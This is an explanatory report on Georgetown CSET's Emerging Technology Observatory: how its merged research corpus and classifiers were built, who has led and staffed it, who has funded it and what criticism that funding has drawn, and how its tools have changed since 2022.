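# The Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown's CSET: founding, staff, funding and development

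## How did CSET's data work become a public observatory?

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) is a free public platform of data tools and datasets on science and technology. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research center at Georgetown University in Washington, DC, launched ETO in 2022 and still runs it. Visitors use it to look up, for example, which countries publish the most research on artificial intelligence (AI), how the supply chain for advanced chips works, or what laws governments have passed on AI. ETO grew out of data that CSET had been gathering since 2019, at first mainly for its own analysts.

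CSET began work in January 2019 in Georgetown's Walsh School of Foreign Service, with Jason Matheny as founding director. It studies how new technologies affect security and offers nonpartisan analysis to policymakers. It planned to concentrate on AI for its first two years because Matheny thought demand for such analysis exceeded supply in that field. In Georgetown University's *Q&A With Jason Matheny*, he recalled that in government he had to decide which technologies the country should develop and which it should guard against, usually with less data than he wanted. He wanted CSET to give his former colleagues the data he had lacked, so he hired people used to working with large datasets on publications, patents and workforces. According to Georgetown University, Dewey Murdick, the first director of data science, founded the center's data operation.

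*CSET at Three*, a report on the center's first three years, states the premise behind those hires, that wise policy on emerging technology first requires an accurate picture of the scientific and technological landscape. In one early case, an estimate circulating in Washington put China's annual spending on AI research and development at $70 billion. CSET's analysts could not pin down an exact number in 2019, but they found that the estimate was probably too high by an order of magnitude.

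A few analysts can analyze one country's spending by reading documents. To find out which lines of research are growing worldwide, and who is pursuing them, they need the research literature in a form that a computer can count. Measuring research through publication data is called bibliometrics, and it took up much of the data team's effort.

### From scattered records to one corpus

Databases of scholarly articles overlap a good deal, and each has gaps. By October 2021 CSET was combining six of them. *New Interactive Resource* (Price, 2021) lists them from CSET's own description: Microsoft Academic Graph, Clarivate's Web of Science, Digital Science's Dimensions, the Chinese National Knowledge Infrastructure (CNKI), the preprint server arXiv, and Papers with Code, a site for machine learning articles. *AI Research Funding Portfolios and Extreme Growth* (Rahkovsky, Toney and colleagues, 2021)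 gives the fullest account of the method, as it stood slightly earlier, before CSET added arXiv and Papers with Code to the other four sources.

Suppose two researchers, Chen and Lefèvre, publish "Finding Lung Nodules in Low-Dose CT Scans with a Neural Network" in 2018. Dimensions has a complete record. Web of Science has the same title, year and DOI (the standard identifier for a publication), but lists the second author as "Lefevre" and has no abstract. arXiv has the preprint, which is dated 2017 and has no DOI. Microsoft Academic Graph has the abstract and the year, but no authors or DOI, and its title is missing a word. Counting each record separately would give four papers instead of one.

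The software first strips accents, punctuation, numbers, markup and spaces from titles, abstracts and surnames, so that "Lefèvre" and "Lefevre" become the same string. It then compares titles, abstracts, years, surnames, DOIs and, within a single database, reference lists. Two records that share at least three of these six identifiers count as one document. The Web of Science record passes easily. The preprint matches on title, abstract and surnames, so it passes despite its earlier date. The Microsoft record shares only the abstract and the year, so the software runs a second test. It joins the title and abstract and computes a fingerprint from overlapping runs of three characters. Nearly identical texts get nearly identical fingerprints, and if the year also matches, the software merges the records.

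As of October 2020, this procedure had reduced 382.8 million records to 237.6 million unique documents, so more than a third of the records were duplicates. Most of CSET's later work with publications relies on the resulting merged corpus.

Organization names need the same treatment. One record may place Chen at "Georgetown Univ." and another at "Georgetown University, Washington, DC", and Georgetown's output looks smaller than it is unless the software maps both to one institution. Large companies are harder. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation* of the merged corpus gives the example of authors who list their employer as "Google", "Google UK" or "Google Cloud Services". The software tries to reconcile such names, but it does not link parts of an organization to their parent. Many records have no usable affiliation. Of the 104.9 million articles that Rahkovsky and colleagues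 eventually analyzed, 40.6 million lacked a country, so any national count from that dataset can include only about three fifths of the articles.

### Finding the AI papers

It is debatable whether the lung paper is an AI paper. It would fit in a medical journal, and specialists disagree about what counts as AI. When the publisher Elsevier asked outside experts to choose keywords for the field, they could not agree on a set.

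Dunham, Melot and Murdick (2020), in *Identifying the Development and Application of Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Text*, got around the problem by using arXiv's subject tags, which authors choose when they upload a paper and editors then review. The team's working definition of AI covered six subjects: artificial intelligence, machine learning, computer vision, natural language processing, robotics and multiagent systems. It trained SciBERT, a language model for scientific text, to predict from a paper's title and abstract whether the paper carried one of these tags. The classifier could then label papers in databases that don't have the tags.

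The team compared three methods of identifying AI papers, using papers from arXiv. Precision is the share of flagged papers that carried an AI tag, and recall is the share of AI-tagged papers that the method flagged. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET's list of 100 keywords and patterns | .76 | .43 | .55 |
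| Keyword-based model adapted from Elsevier | .74 | .49 | .59 |
| SciBERT classifier, all six subjects | .83 | .85 | .84 |

The keyword list missed more than half of the AI papers. It did best on papers from 2019, the year the team wrote it, and steadily worse on older ones, because the field's vocabulary had changed. A classifier trained on arXiv can pick up new vocabulary through retraining, without experts having to revise a list.

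These scores, however, are for papers on arXiv, which is strongest in physics, mathematics and computer science. Papers elsewhere had no tags to test against, so Dunham and colleagues looked for indirect signs that the labels made sense. For instance, a model for identifying AI papers flagged 96 percent of the articles in the *Journal of AI Research*. That result is reassuring, but articles in an AI journal are a fairly easy case. Papers like Chen and Lefèvre's are harder to label because they apply AI in a field whose authors seldom post to arXiv.

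A second weakness was that the classifier worked only on English text. For Chinese-language articles, about 11 percent of the total, Rahkovsky and colleagues searched for Chinese terms and phrases, the kind of method that had done poorly in the English test. Comparisons of Chinese and American AI research, which mattered to CSET, therefore mixed results from two methods. The lung paper, in English and from 2018, would go to the classifier, which would probably label it as AI. A separate model would probably label it as computer vision.

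### Grouping papers by who cites whom

Subject labels are coarse, so the team sorted papers into finer groups called research clusters, whose articles cite one another more than they cite articles outside their cluster. The idea goes back to the philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn, who suggested identifying research communities through their communications.

Rahkovsky and colleagues started with the 54.7 million articles that had at least one reference and at least one citation, and the 1.4 billion citation links in the data. They ran the Leiden algorithm, a standard method for finding groups in networks. It looks for the grouping with the highest modularity, which is the density of links inside groups minus the density that random assignment would produce. The team tried 20 values for the resolution setting, which controls how fine the groups are, aiming for an average of several hundred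 articles per group. They then dissolved every group with fewer than 50 articles, because these were noisy and changed from run to run. That left 126,915 clusters.

Suppose the lung paper has 40 citation links, 28 of them to other work on automated reading of chest scans. It will very likely be grouped with that work. If it had come out last week, with references but no citations yet, it would have been left out of the initial clustering, and the software would have added it afterwards to the cluster it shared the most links with. Two rounds of these additions brought the total to 104.9 million articles, leaving out about four million that had only weak connections.

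A cluster counts as an AI cluster if more than half of its articles carry the AI label, and only 600 clusters met that threshold. The team then drew all active clusters as dots on a map, placing strongly connected ones close together. The strength of the connection from cluster A to cluster B is the number of citation links between them divided by all of A's links to other clusters. Each dot's color shows the most common field among its papers, so the lung paper, though labeled as AI, could well be in a dot colored for medicine.

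The team also forecast which clusters would grow fast, meaning that their share of world research output would rise by at least 8 percent a year for three years. The forecast was a weighted sum of four standardized measures:

score = 0.473 × paper vitality + 0.292 × growth stage + 0.113 × top-source papers + 0.1 × citation vitality

Paper vitality is higher when a cluster's articles are younger, and citation vitality is higher when the articles that cite them are younger. Growth stage falls with the years since the cluster's share of output peaked. The last term is the logarithm of the number of papers in 250 leading journals and conferences. When the team ran the model on past data, its average score was 0.17, meaning that of every 100 clusters that the model picked or that grew fast, about 17 were both. Fast growth is rare and hard to predict, so a user who filters for it gets a list of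 leads to check.

The clusters themselves fared better, with modularity barely changing between repeated runs. But on average, only 24 percent of a review article's references fell into the same cluster as the review, which suggests that clusters are narrower than what a specialist would consider a topic. Citation links were also much sparser in some languages than in others. Of 12.1 million documents with Japanese titles, only about half a million had any citation link that the software could detect. Rahkovsky and colleagues thought that most of the rest were probably not scientific articles.

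CSET has since rebuilt parts of this system. Microsoft discontinued its index at the end of 2021, and CSET replaced it with OpenAlex, an open dataset. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Introducing latest Map of Science enhancements* reported that the team could no longer integrate data from CNKI, though more than 16 million publications with Chinese affiliations remained. The Observatory now puts the corpus at over 280 million articles from five sources and advises particular caution with figures on Chinese organizations, funders and authors. The larger corpus does not make up for the loss of CNKI, which is serious for a center so focused on China. The Observatory's *Documentation* of the cluster dataset explains that since December 2025 the team has grouped papers into about 91,000 clusters by the similarity of their titles and abstracts as well as by citation.

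### Public tools before the platform

*CSET at Three* reported that CSET had 53 full-time staff and 65 analysis-ready datasets, and that it held about 240 million scholarly documents and about 55 million patents. Staff and students had spent about 40,000 hours curating and annotating data since 2019. The report may have used an older document count, since its figure is close to the 237.6 million of October 2020, while CSET's text for the Map of Science gave more than 260 million in October 2021. CSET's *Creating a Map of Science and Measuring the Role of AI* estimated that the corpus held roughly 90 percent of the world's scientific literature.

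One part of this, the Map of Science, had been open to outsiders since October 2021, when it went online as an interactive tool with 17 filters. CSET's *Map of Science Updates and User Interface Launch* gives an example search for clusters in which at least a quarter of the papers concern AI, the model forecasts extreme growth, and the United States is the most common author country. One result is cluster 23378, on malware detection and malicious JavaScript. Clicking its dot on the map brings up the cluster's key papers, leading institutions and funders.

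CSET had other public resources by then, which CSET described in the same three-year report:

- PARAT, the Private-sector AI-Related Activity Tracker, covered companies' AI research and development and drew on the merged corpus.
- A legislation tracker followed US federal bills on emerging technology and national security.
- Two trackers dealt with China, one with state-sponsored programs to recruit researchers and the other with the budgets of more than two dozen high-level government bodies.

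CSET also had a satellite map of China's National Cybersecurity Center in Wuhan and a forecasting site, Foretell, which it was preparing to hand over to a new host. CSET had developed the tools one at a time, and they were at separate web addresses or among its publications. It lacked a common place for them and a team whose main job was to maintain them.

### The launch and its argument

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) launched in 2022 with three tools: an updated Map of Science; the Country Activity Tracker, a dashboard of national AI activity; and the Supply Chain Explorer, a guide to how the world makes semiconductors. CSET called only the last of these "brand-new". A public seminar followed on 5 December, with an invitation from Georgetown University titled *Introducing the Emerging Technology Observatory*. Zachary Arnold, ETO's analytic lead, introduced the tools there and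 discussed them with Melissa Flagg, a CSET adviser and former Pentagon research official, and John VerWey, a trade controls specialist who consulted for CSET.

ETO was part of wider changes at CSET. In a letter looking back on 2022, CSET's executive director wrote that the center had reorganized its analysts around lines of research and, alongside ETO, had started a Foundational Research Grants program. The stated purpose was to make CSET more sustainable and easier to manage. Twenty-one people joined the staff that year.

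At the launch, the Emerging Technology Observatory argued that articles, patents, job postings, financial transactions and news all contain data on research and innovation that could, in theory, improve decisions about technology. In practice, it said, obtaining and making sense of the data takes data scientists, software engineers, people to collect open sources and people to check quality, and even the largest and wealthiest organizations may not manage it. CSET would therefore do that work and publish the results so that users could concentrate on analysis and action.

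The lung paper shows why this is plausible. Someone has to discover that four records describe one article, and that takes the same effort whether one analyst or ten thousand use the answer. If every ministry, newspaper and university department did it separately, most of the labor would be repetition. Flagg, a former deputy assistant secretary of defense for research, gave some support to the claim about wealthy organizations. She said in *CSET at Three* that she had more data and analytic ability at CSET than she had had inside the Pentagon. She was a former senior fellow of the center speaking in its own promotional report, so her word is hardly independent, though she had worked in both places.

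The argument is strongest for a first look at a subject. Emerging Technology Observatory's *R&D insights at lightning speed* describes how the team looked for hot topics in Chinese AI research, using a few filters to narrow hundreds of millions of articles to a handful of clusters, including one on hyperspectral image processing. The team called the results "starting points" for further analysis, which is about right given the gaps in affiliations and the modest record of the growth forecasts.

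CSET has since changed its statement of purpose slightly. In 2022 it promised "high-quality, actionable data resources" on the global technology landscape, in the form of tools, dashboards and visualizations. Today the Emerging Technology Observatory offers "open, high-quality data resources" to inform critical decisions. The platform was free and public from the start, but the word "open" fits a site that now lists datasets alongside its tools, several of them under open licenses according to CSET. The word does not apply to the merged corpus, which CSET cannot release in raw form because part of the data belongs to commercial providers.

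## Who has led and staffed the Observatory?

Zachary Arnold, who presented the first three tools at the launch seminar, worked in law before moving to data work. According to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Zachary Arnold Bio* (2021), he earned a degree in social studies from Harvard and a law degree from Yale, clerked on a federal appeals court and worked at the law firm Latham & Watkins. He had also researched and produced documentary films.

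By September 2019, in CSET's first year, he was publishing there as a research fellow. Much of his work put numbers on things that people in Washington argued about without them. With Ashwin Acharya he wrote the provisional findings on Chinese public spending on AI research, the subject of the inflated $70 billion estimate. His staff profile, CSET's *Zachary Arnold*, links to dozens of other pieces, mostly on money and people:

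- *Tracking AI Investment* (2020) covered privately held AI companies, which took in nearly $40 billion in disclosed investment in 2019. American companies attracted 64 percent of it.
- Two studies dealt with Chinese guidance funds, the public-private funds through which China's government steers capital into strategic technologies. One of them drew only on Chinese-language sources.
- His immigration research covered the foreign students who earn AI doctorates in the United States. More than 80 percent of them stay for at least five years. He and his colleague Remco Zwetsloot argued against banning Chinese students from science and engineering programs.
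- A policy brief on AI accidents argued that malfunctions will cost more as machine learning systems spread.

In March 2021 he testified about how China uses financial capital before the US-China commission, which advises Congress. He has also been a fellow with the Senate Foreign Relations Committee.

Arnold was a lawyer, but he had spent about three years as the kind of analyst ETO wanted to serve with its data platform, one with policy questions and no easy way to answer them with numbers. He had also worked on the problem of measuring AI activity. His 2020 brief *Identifying AI-Related Companies* proposed a way to decide which firms count as AI companies, which any tracker of corporate AI activity has to do first.

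### What the lead did

Arnold was ETO's analytic lead at the launch and later became its project lead. CSET describes the job as product strategy, research, analytic writing, and outreach to users. In practice, this meant deciding which questions a tool should answer, explaining its results in plain language, and finding out whether anybody used it. Some contact with users is one-to-one, and Emerging Technology Observatory's *Support* offers live help from staff during weekly "office hours".

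Arnold also spoke to journalists. He and his CSET colleague Ngor Luong commented for a *Nature* article on new data from PARAT, the company tracker that ETO had taken on. He and Jacob Feldgoise, a data analyst at CSET, did the same for a *Nature* article on China's growing presence in basic research on future computing hardware. *The Economist* consulted him for an article on the rapid growth of Chinese science. This coverage brought CSET's data to people who wouldn't use a dashboard, but readers who see only a publication count may misinterpret it. An analyst who knows how the team produced the numbers can point out that a country may publish the most papers on future hardware and still struggle to manufacture today's chips.

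He also wrote about subjects other than ETO's data in those years. He, his CSET colleague Josh Goldstein and others wrote a *Nature* commentary on how AI could improve science advice for policymakers. He and Helen Toner, who would later run CSET, wrote in *Lawfare* about divisions within the AI community over the technology's risks.

### The engineering side

Jennifer Melot ran the technical half of the project. She studied computer science and linguistics at MIT, then worked at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a government-funded research center. Her group there developed and tested language technology for government sponsors, including software that gives feedback on pronunciation. She joined CSET's data team as a senior software engineer. According to her CSET profile, *Jennifer Melot*, she automated and scaled up the data pipelines and designed user interfaces. She wrote the 2020 paper on the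 AI classifier with two others, and her profile links to two of CSET's early interactive products, the map of the cybersecurity center in Wuhan and a catalog of AI education programs.

CSET still listed her as a senior software engineer in January 2022, so she probably became ETO's technical lead later that year, around the launch. Her Airflow Summit speaker biography, *Jennifer Melot*, describes the job as managing a small engineering team and building data pipelines and web applications. Airflow, the conference's subject, is software that runs the steps of a pipeline in the right order and on schedule. For ETO, those steps run from fetching new article records to updating a website. If one fails unnoticed, the site keeps showing old or wrong figures, so much of the engineering is upkeep that visitors never see.

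The analytic and technical sides overlapped a good deal. In December 2024 Arnold and Melot published *Identifying Emerging Technologies in Research* with Catherine Aiken, the head of the data team, and James Dunham, the data scientist who had led the work on the AI classifier. The paper presented two new ways of finding relevant articles in CSET's corpus and applied them to cybersecurity, large language models, and chip design and fabrication. That month ETO also added research on chips and language models to its tools, and in March 2025 it published an overview of global chip research. Such work would be hard to divide into analysis and engineering, because a subject label is useful only if it matches what a policymaker means by "chip research" and can be applied reliably to hundreds of millions of records.

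### ETO's place inside CSET

ETO depends on CSET's data team for data and staff. Catherine Aiken has directed data science and research at CSET since at least January 2022. She has a doctorate in political science from the University of Maryland and joined CSET as its survey specialist. According to CSET's *Catherine Aiken*, she designed and led all of the center's surveys, including one on whether AI professionals would work on projects funded by the Defense Department. She later testified before the National AI Advisory Committee on how to measure progress in American AI research.

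Her deputy, Ronnie Kinoshita, also used to be CSET's survey specialist. The two are in charge of CSET's data, and both are social scientists by training. Kinoshita has a master's degree in industrial-organizational psychology, the study of people at work. According to CSET, her job is to align the data team's projects with analysts' needs and the center's strategy. She also coaches colleagues on research design and presenting data.

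Brian Love, a senior software engineer, works on ETO. According to CSET's *Brian Love*, he previously earned a degree in mathematics and computer science, then spent nearly eleven years at the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service, where he worked on data processing, high-performance computing and web development.

As of October 2026, CSET's *Data* listed 13 people on the data team: Aiken, Kinoshita, four engineers, two data scientists, four data research analysts and a translation manager. The team also supports CSET's own research, so fewer than 13 people work on ETO at any moment, but CSET does not say how many.

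Job notices give a better idea of what these people do. CSET's *Data Scientist*, from 2026, sought someone to load large datasets, classify and cluster their contents, and identify names that refer to the same entity. Tech Jobs for Good's *Software Engineer*, from 2025, sought a generalist for ETO who could build websites, pipelines and programs that collect text from other sites. CSET's *UX Engineer*, from 2026, offered $115,000 to $135,000 a year for someone to interview users, test prototypes and write the code that visitors see. CSET appears to have filled that post within months, since Katie Kunesh has the title on the October list.

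CSET has used translators from the start because much of the information it seeks about China is available only in Chinese. Ben Murphy manages translation and belongs to the data team. Within ETO, language skills matter most for Scout, which helps users find Chinese-language writing on science and technology. Its regular editors' picks also require people who can judge which articles matter.

Students and guests have written some of the analysis on the Emerging Technology Observatory's blog. In June 2024 Lindsay Jenkins, a Georgetown student of bioethics, cognitive science and classics, used the Map of Science to explore AI in reproductive healthcare. That October Ashley Lin, who studied science, technology and international affairs at Georgetown, wrote about bottlenecks in the chip supply chain. Students Angela Wang and Isabella Delach covered China's debate over Nvidia's H200 chip in April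 2026. Student work is inexpensive for a small project, and it also tests the tools. If a classics student can get useful results from the Map of Science, its interface probably works well.

Outside researchers have contributed too. In 2025 seven members of the MIT AI Risk Initiative worked with two CSET analysts, Mina Narayanan and Adrian Thinnyun, to sort more than 950 AI governance documents by the risks, actors and sectors they cover. The documents came from AGORA, ETO's collection of AI laws and standards.

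### Changes at the top of CSET

Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, left in 2021, and Dewey Murdick succeeded him. Murdick had led science analytics at the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, a philanthropic organization, before joining CSET. He had built CSET's data holdings and was running the center when it opened them to the public through ETO.

Murdick left in 2025. Helen Toner took over as interim executive director on 2 September, according to CSET's *Helen Toner Named Interim Executive Director* (2025). She had helped set CSET's strategy since its founding and had led its Foundational Research Grants program. Georgetown Tech & Society's *Helen Toner* now gives her title as executive director. Cara LaPointe joined as director of analysis in fall 2025.

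The new leadership reviewed CSET's strategy. In CSET's *Letter from the Director* (2026), Toner named Project Atlas as one of four areas for investment. The data team leads this project, which uses large language models to extract information from scientific papers and identify emerging fields. Melissa Flagg, who spoke at ETO's launch seminar, sits on its advisory council. According to CSET's *Project Atlas*, the project will also improve the Map of Science and expand the Research Almanac, ETO's guide to research trends. Two of ETO's tools are therefore being developed under another project's name, which makes it harder to distinguish ETO's staff from the rest of the data team.

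### Who leads ETO now?

CSET lists both Arnold and Melot as alumni but has not said publicly when or why either left. Some biographies elsewhere are out of date. Lawfare's *Zachary Arnold*, for example, still lists Arnold as ETO's analytic lead.

Their publications and CSET's staff list narrow the dates somewhat. Both are named on the December 2024 paper, but neither is listed in CSET's *Our Team* as of July 2026. Arnold probably stayed into 2025, because CSET lists his work newest first and puts two items above that paper: the *Nature* article on computing hardware and a *National Interest* opinion piece in which he and Thinnyun called for industry-led self-regulation of AI. There is no comparable sign of later work by Melot.

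Who leads ETO now is not public either. Nobody on the July 2026 staff list has the title of project lead, analytic lead or technical lead for ETO, and the list links only two people, Love and Thinnyun, to the platform by name. Thinnyun comes closest to being Arnold's successor. He has a master's degree in computer science and first came to CSET for a year as a Horizon Junior Fellow, through a program that places people with technical training in policy jobs. According to CSET's *Adrian Thinnyun*, he spent that year "overseeing the ETO platform" and dealing with its users in government, universities and industry, which sounds much like part of Arnold's old job. But he is now a data research analyst who "supports" ETO.

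Most likely, Aiken has overall responsibility and the data team shares the daily work. CSET credits the team with maintaining ETO's public tools and datasets, and the UX engineer hired to work on ETO's websites reports to Aiken. This may be a smaller change than it looks. The 2025 notice for a software engineer already described ETO as an effort of the data science team and listed Aiken as the new engineer's supervisor. Melot may have left by then, or ETO's engineers may have reported to Aiken all along.

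Work on the platform has continued. The Emerging Technology Observatory published 14 blog posts in the first half of 2026, compared with 10 in the first half of 2025. But Scout's editors' picks, which appeared roughly monthly in 2024, fell from five editions to three over the same periods. The drop would fit a team with less time for manual work, although CSET may have decided to spend the time on other things.

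## Who has paid for the Observatory?

CSET does not publish a separate budget for ETO. Members of CSET's data team maintain the platform, so CSET's general funding probably covers much of ETO's cost. Most of that funding came from Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. A few donors have also funded ETO or CSET's data work specifically.

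### Open Philanthropy's grants to CSET

Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* describes the grant that launched CSET and lists two later grants for general support, which CSET could spend on the organization as a whole.

| Date | Amount | Term | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | $55 million | Five years | Launching CSET |
| January 2021 | $8 million | Not stated | General support |
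| August 2021 | $38.92 million | Three years | General support, particularly for work on security and AI |

The three grants add up to $101.92 million, or about $14.6 million a year if CSET spread them evenly from 2019 through 2025. In 2021 CSET announced that Open Philanthropy had increased its grant by $42 million, bringing total funding to more than $100 million for 2019 to 2025. The announced increase is about $3 million more than the August grant, and neither organization explains the difference.

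According to The Hoya, Georgetown's student newspaper, CSET planned to spend much of the new money on its main operations, including more staff and research capacity. ETO launched the following year, so its early costs fell within the period this money covered.

### Why Open Philanthropy backed the center

Open Philanthropy expected governments to face more frequent demands to act if AI kept advancing quickly. Governments' funding decisions and regulations could greatly change AI's benefits and risks, but nobody could yet say which decisions would be right. Open Philanthropy therefore wanted policymakers to have good advice when they had to decide.

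Open Philanthropy also thought that national security officials were often too focused on technological superiority, a view that drew on *Technology Roulette*, a report by former Navy secretary Richard Danzig. A country can lead in AI and still suffer a serious accident, or get into an arms race in which each side is tempted to strike first. Open Philanthropy feared that a single-minded pursuit of superiority would make such outcomes more likely. It had paid for outreach about Danzig's report, and Danzig later became a small donor to CSET.

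Open Philanthropy chose CSET largely because of Matheny, who had run the US intelligence community's research agency. It asked leaders in defense, intelligence and policy about him and concluded that they respected him. It also considered him unusually attentive to the risks of new technology. His founding team included Murdick and Toner, a former senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy.

One of CSET's original goals was to assess global developments in key technology areas, which is close to what ETO does now. The others were to write reports and briefings for policymakers and to train people for policy jobs. Open Philanthropy did not mention a public data platform when it explained its reasons for the grant.

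The foundation called the grant "an excellent bet" but listed several reservations:

- The risks of advanced AI were speculative and poorly understood, so it might be too early to give useful advice.
- By drawing attention to AI and security, CSET might prompt governments to regulate too soon and do harm. Open Philanthropy trusted CSET to communicate carefully.
- A new organization would run into problems that nobody had foreseen.
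- Matheny's leadership was a substantial part of the case, and if he left, Open Philanthropy would "need to reconsider" its support.

Matheny left for the White House in early 2021, and the $38.92 million grant followed that August. Open Philanthropy does not mention his departure in its short description of the grant, so it is unclear how much it reconsidered its support. By then it could judge CSET on more than its founder's reputation, since CSET had published more than 120 reports and the new director came from the founding team that Open Philanthropy had praised. Murdick told The Hoya that the first grant had been "basically a risk" and that the new one validated the center's work.

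### Money for ETO and its data

When it launched in 2022, the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) thanked Open Philanthropy and the Musk Foundation, Elon Musk's charity, for funding its first three tools and the wider platform. It did not state the amounts, and CSET's donor lists do not separate gifts for ETO from other gifts.

CSET's annual report for 2023 lists the Musk Foundation among donors of $1 million to $6 million. The list is evidently cumulative, since it puts Open Philanthropy at over $100 million. The Musk Foundation had therefore given CSET at most $6 million by then, for ETO and anything else. Open Philanthropy's share is harder to estimate. None of its three grants was specifically for ETO, so the thanks may refer to general support that CSET chose to spend on the platform.

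CSET announced a $2 million award from Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm, which is the clearest case of funding for ETO's data. The award pays for Project Atlas, in which the data team is using large language models to extract metadata from research and describe the global scientific landscape. Many of CSET's records lack metadata such as an author's institution and country, so better extraction could improve the national counts in ETO's tools.

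As part of the project, CSET also plans a Map of Patents, new ways to summarize research and predict its growth, and connections to other organizations' open data. Better growth prediction would be welcome because the original forecasts had a modest record.

Google.org almost certainly made the award in 2025. It is not on the donor list in CSET's *2024 Annual Report* (2025), but CSET's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) lists it among donors that gave at least $1 million in 2025. The same report describes Project Atlas as the center's newest initiative "entering 2026".

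The National Science Foundation, a US government agency, has supported the data team on a smaller scale. It helped fund a 2025 workshop where more than 30 experts discussed open science, the study of science itself, and how AI could help both.

### After the 2021 grants

CSET had started looking for other donors well before 2025. In the 2023 annual report, Murdick promised to diversify its funding. The next year, CSET added Microsoft, Google Research, the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative and a safety fund run by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, to its donor list. It also lowered the list's top category from $100 million to $10 million, which makes Open Philanthropy's lead over the other donors look smaller than it was.

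CSET thanks 13 donors for gifts in 2025, and neither Open Philanthropy nor Coefficient Giving is among them. Google.org and an individual, Craig Falls, each gave at least $1 million. Former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, the NobleReach Foundation, the Smith Richardson Foundation and the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation each gave between $100,000 and $999,999. Apple and the defense contractors Forterra and Leidos gave smaller sums, and Nvidia gave less than $15,000.

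CSET's *Funding Policy*, which lists donors' cumulative support, puts Falls below $10 million. These ranges give a rough total of $3.4 million to $16.4 million in gifts for 2025, if CSET received all of Google.org's award that year. Only a total near the top of that range would match the $14.6 million a year from Open Philanthropy. CSET may also have had money left from earlier grants, so the estimate does not show how much it could spend.

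The newer grants also come on different terms. Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University For The Center For Security And Emerging Technology* records a flexible grant of $275,000 in October 2024, which lasted only 12 months and was less than a hundredth of Open Philanthropy's August 2021 grant. Google.org's award is much larger than Hewlett's, but CSET has to spend it on a defined project. That suits ETO while the project is adding features the platform needs. It is less clear who will pay for routine upkeep afterward, since the site is free and earns nothing from its users.

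CSET has also set up a membership program, CSET Forum, for companies, foundations and individuals who want to support the center and have closer contact with its experts. CSET has not published how much the program raises, and it has not announced a grant to succeed the one from August 2021.

### Criticism of the funding

Most criticism of CSET's funding is about Open Philanthropy's influence on AI policy in Washington. Brendan Bordelon's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Politico, October 2023) reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit Open Philanthropy had helped create. Open Philanthropy had also given tens of millions of dollars to think tanks, and Bordelon wrote that it funded CSET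 "almost entirely". In Fortune a few days later, Lazzaro (2023) described this as covert influence.

Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Bordelon that a focus on threats to human survival would distract lawmakers from harms that AI already causes, such as bias and misinformation. She also worried that experts funded by Open Philanthropy would push for licensing requirements that only a few large companies could meet. Such requirements would benefit OpenAI and Anthropic, and Open Philanthropy had ties to both. It had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic. Luke Muehlhauser, who investigated the grants to CSET for Open Philanthropy, sat on Anthropic's board.

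The people involved rejected these charges. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, said it was "misguided" to think that financial interests motivated the foundation or its grantees. He added that many grantees did not share the foundation's concerns about catastrophic risk, and that rules for the most advanced models would give smaller developers an advantage. Moskovitz promised to put any returns from Anthropic into philanthropy. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, who had worked with Arnold at CSET, said the fellowship did not pursue particular policy goals.

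Tessa Baker, speaking for CSET, said that the center had "complete and independent discretion" over its projects and recommendations, and that some of its researchers had emphasized AI's present harms. Murdick had similarly argued in 2021 that Open Philanthropy's funding let researchers choose the most important topics without being tied to short-term deliverables. CSET says its agenda comes from policymakers' questions and its staff's ideas.

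Bordelon was right that CSET depended on one funder, at least in its early years. The evidence that this changed its research is much weaker, and he gave no example of Open Philanthropy altering a CSET finding. General support makes such interference less likely, because the funder does not commission particular reports. But a center that relies on one foundation still has a reason to keep it happy. A foundation can also get the advice it favors by choosing people who already agree with it, and Open Philanthropy backed CSET partly because it thought Matheny shared its concerns.

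The *Washington Examiner* renewed the criticism in April 2026 with *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*. While at the White House, Matheny had brought in Ben Buchanan from CSET to help write AI policy. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, and the federal government reimbursed the university. Buchanan helped design limits on exports of advanced chips to China, which Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep. He said he had followed all legal and ethics rules and answered only to President Biden and senior White House staff. The newspaper acknowledged that ties to CSET did not prove that its donors were dictating anyone's views. It put Open Philanthropy's support at $97 million, about $5 million less than the total of the three grants, probably because it added only the $55 million and the announced $42 million.

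Neither Bordelon nor the Washington Examiner mentioned ETO or disputed its data. But the platform is linked to Horizon through Adrian Thinnyun, who oversaw it during his year as a Horizon Junior Fellow. A funder would find it hard to tilt publication counts that software produces from outside databases, but could more easily affect which subjects get a tool. Two of the three launch tools covered AI and chips, which fits Open Philanthropy's interests, though CSET had its own reasons to start there.

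Donations from technology companies raise a more direct conflict of interest for ETO. CSET has received money from Apple, Microsoft, Nvidia and Google.org. ETO's company tracker, PARAT, covers the AI activities of S&P 500 firms, including those three companies and Google's parent company. The conflict-of-interest rules in CSET's funding policy cover employees' outside interests but not donors whose work CSET measures. Outsiders can check some of ETO's figures against its published methods and open datasets, but they cannot inspect the full merged corpus.

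## How has the set of tools changed since 2022?

ETO launched with three tools and has since added seven. It retired two of those seven in March 2026, which left the eight tools listed on its home page in December 2026.

| Tool | Release on ETO | Subject | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map of Science | September 2022 | Clusters of research articles | Active, rebuilt in December 2025 |
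| Country Activity Tracker | September 2022 | AI research, patents and investment by country | Active |
| Supply Chain Explorer | September 2022 | Production of advanced chips | Active |
| Research Almanac | May 2023 | Trends in selected research topics | Active |
| ORCA | July 2023 | Open-source software used in research | Retired |
| Scout | September 2023 | Chinese-language writing on technology | Active |
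| PARAT | June 2024 | Companies' AI activity | Retired |
| AGORA | December 2024 | AI laws, regulations and standards | Active |
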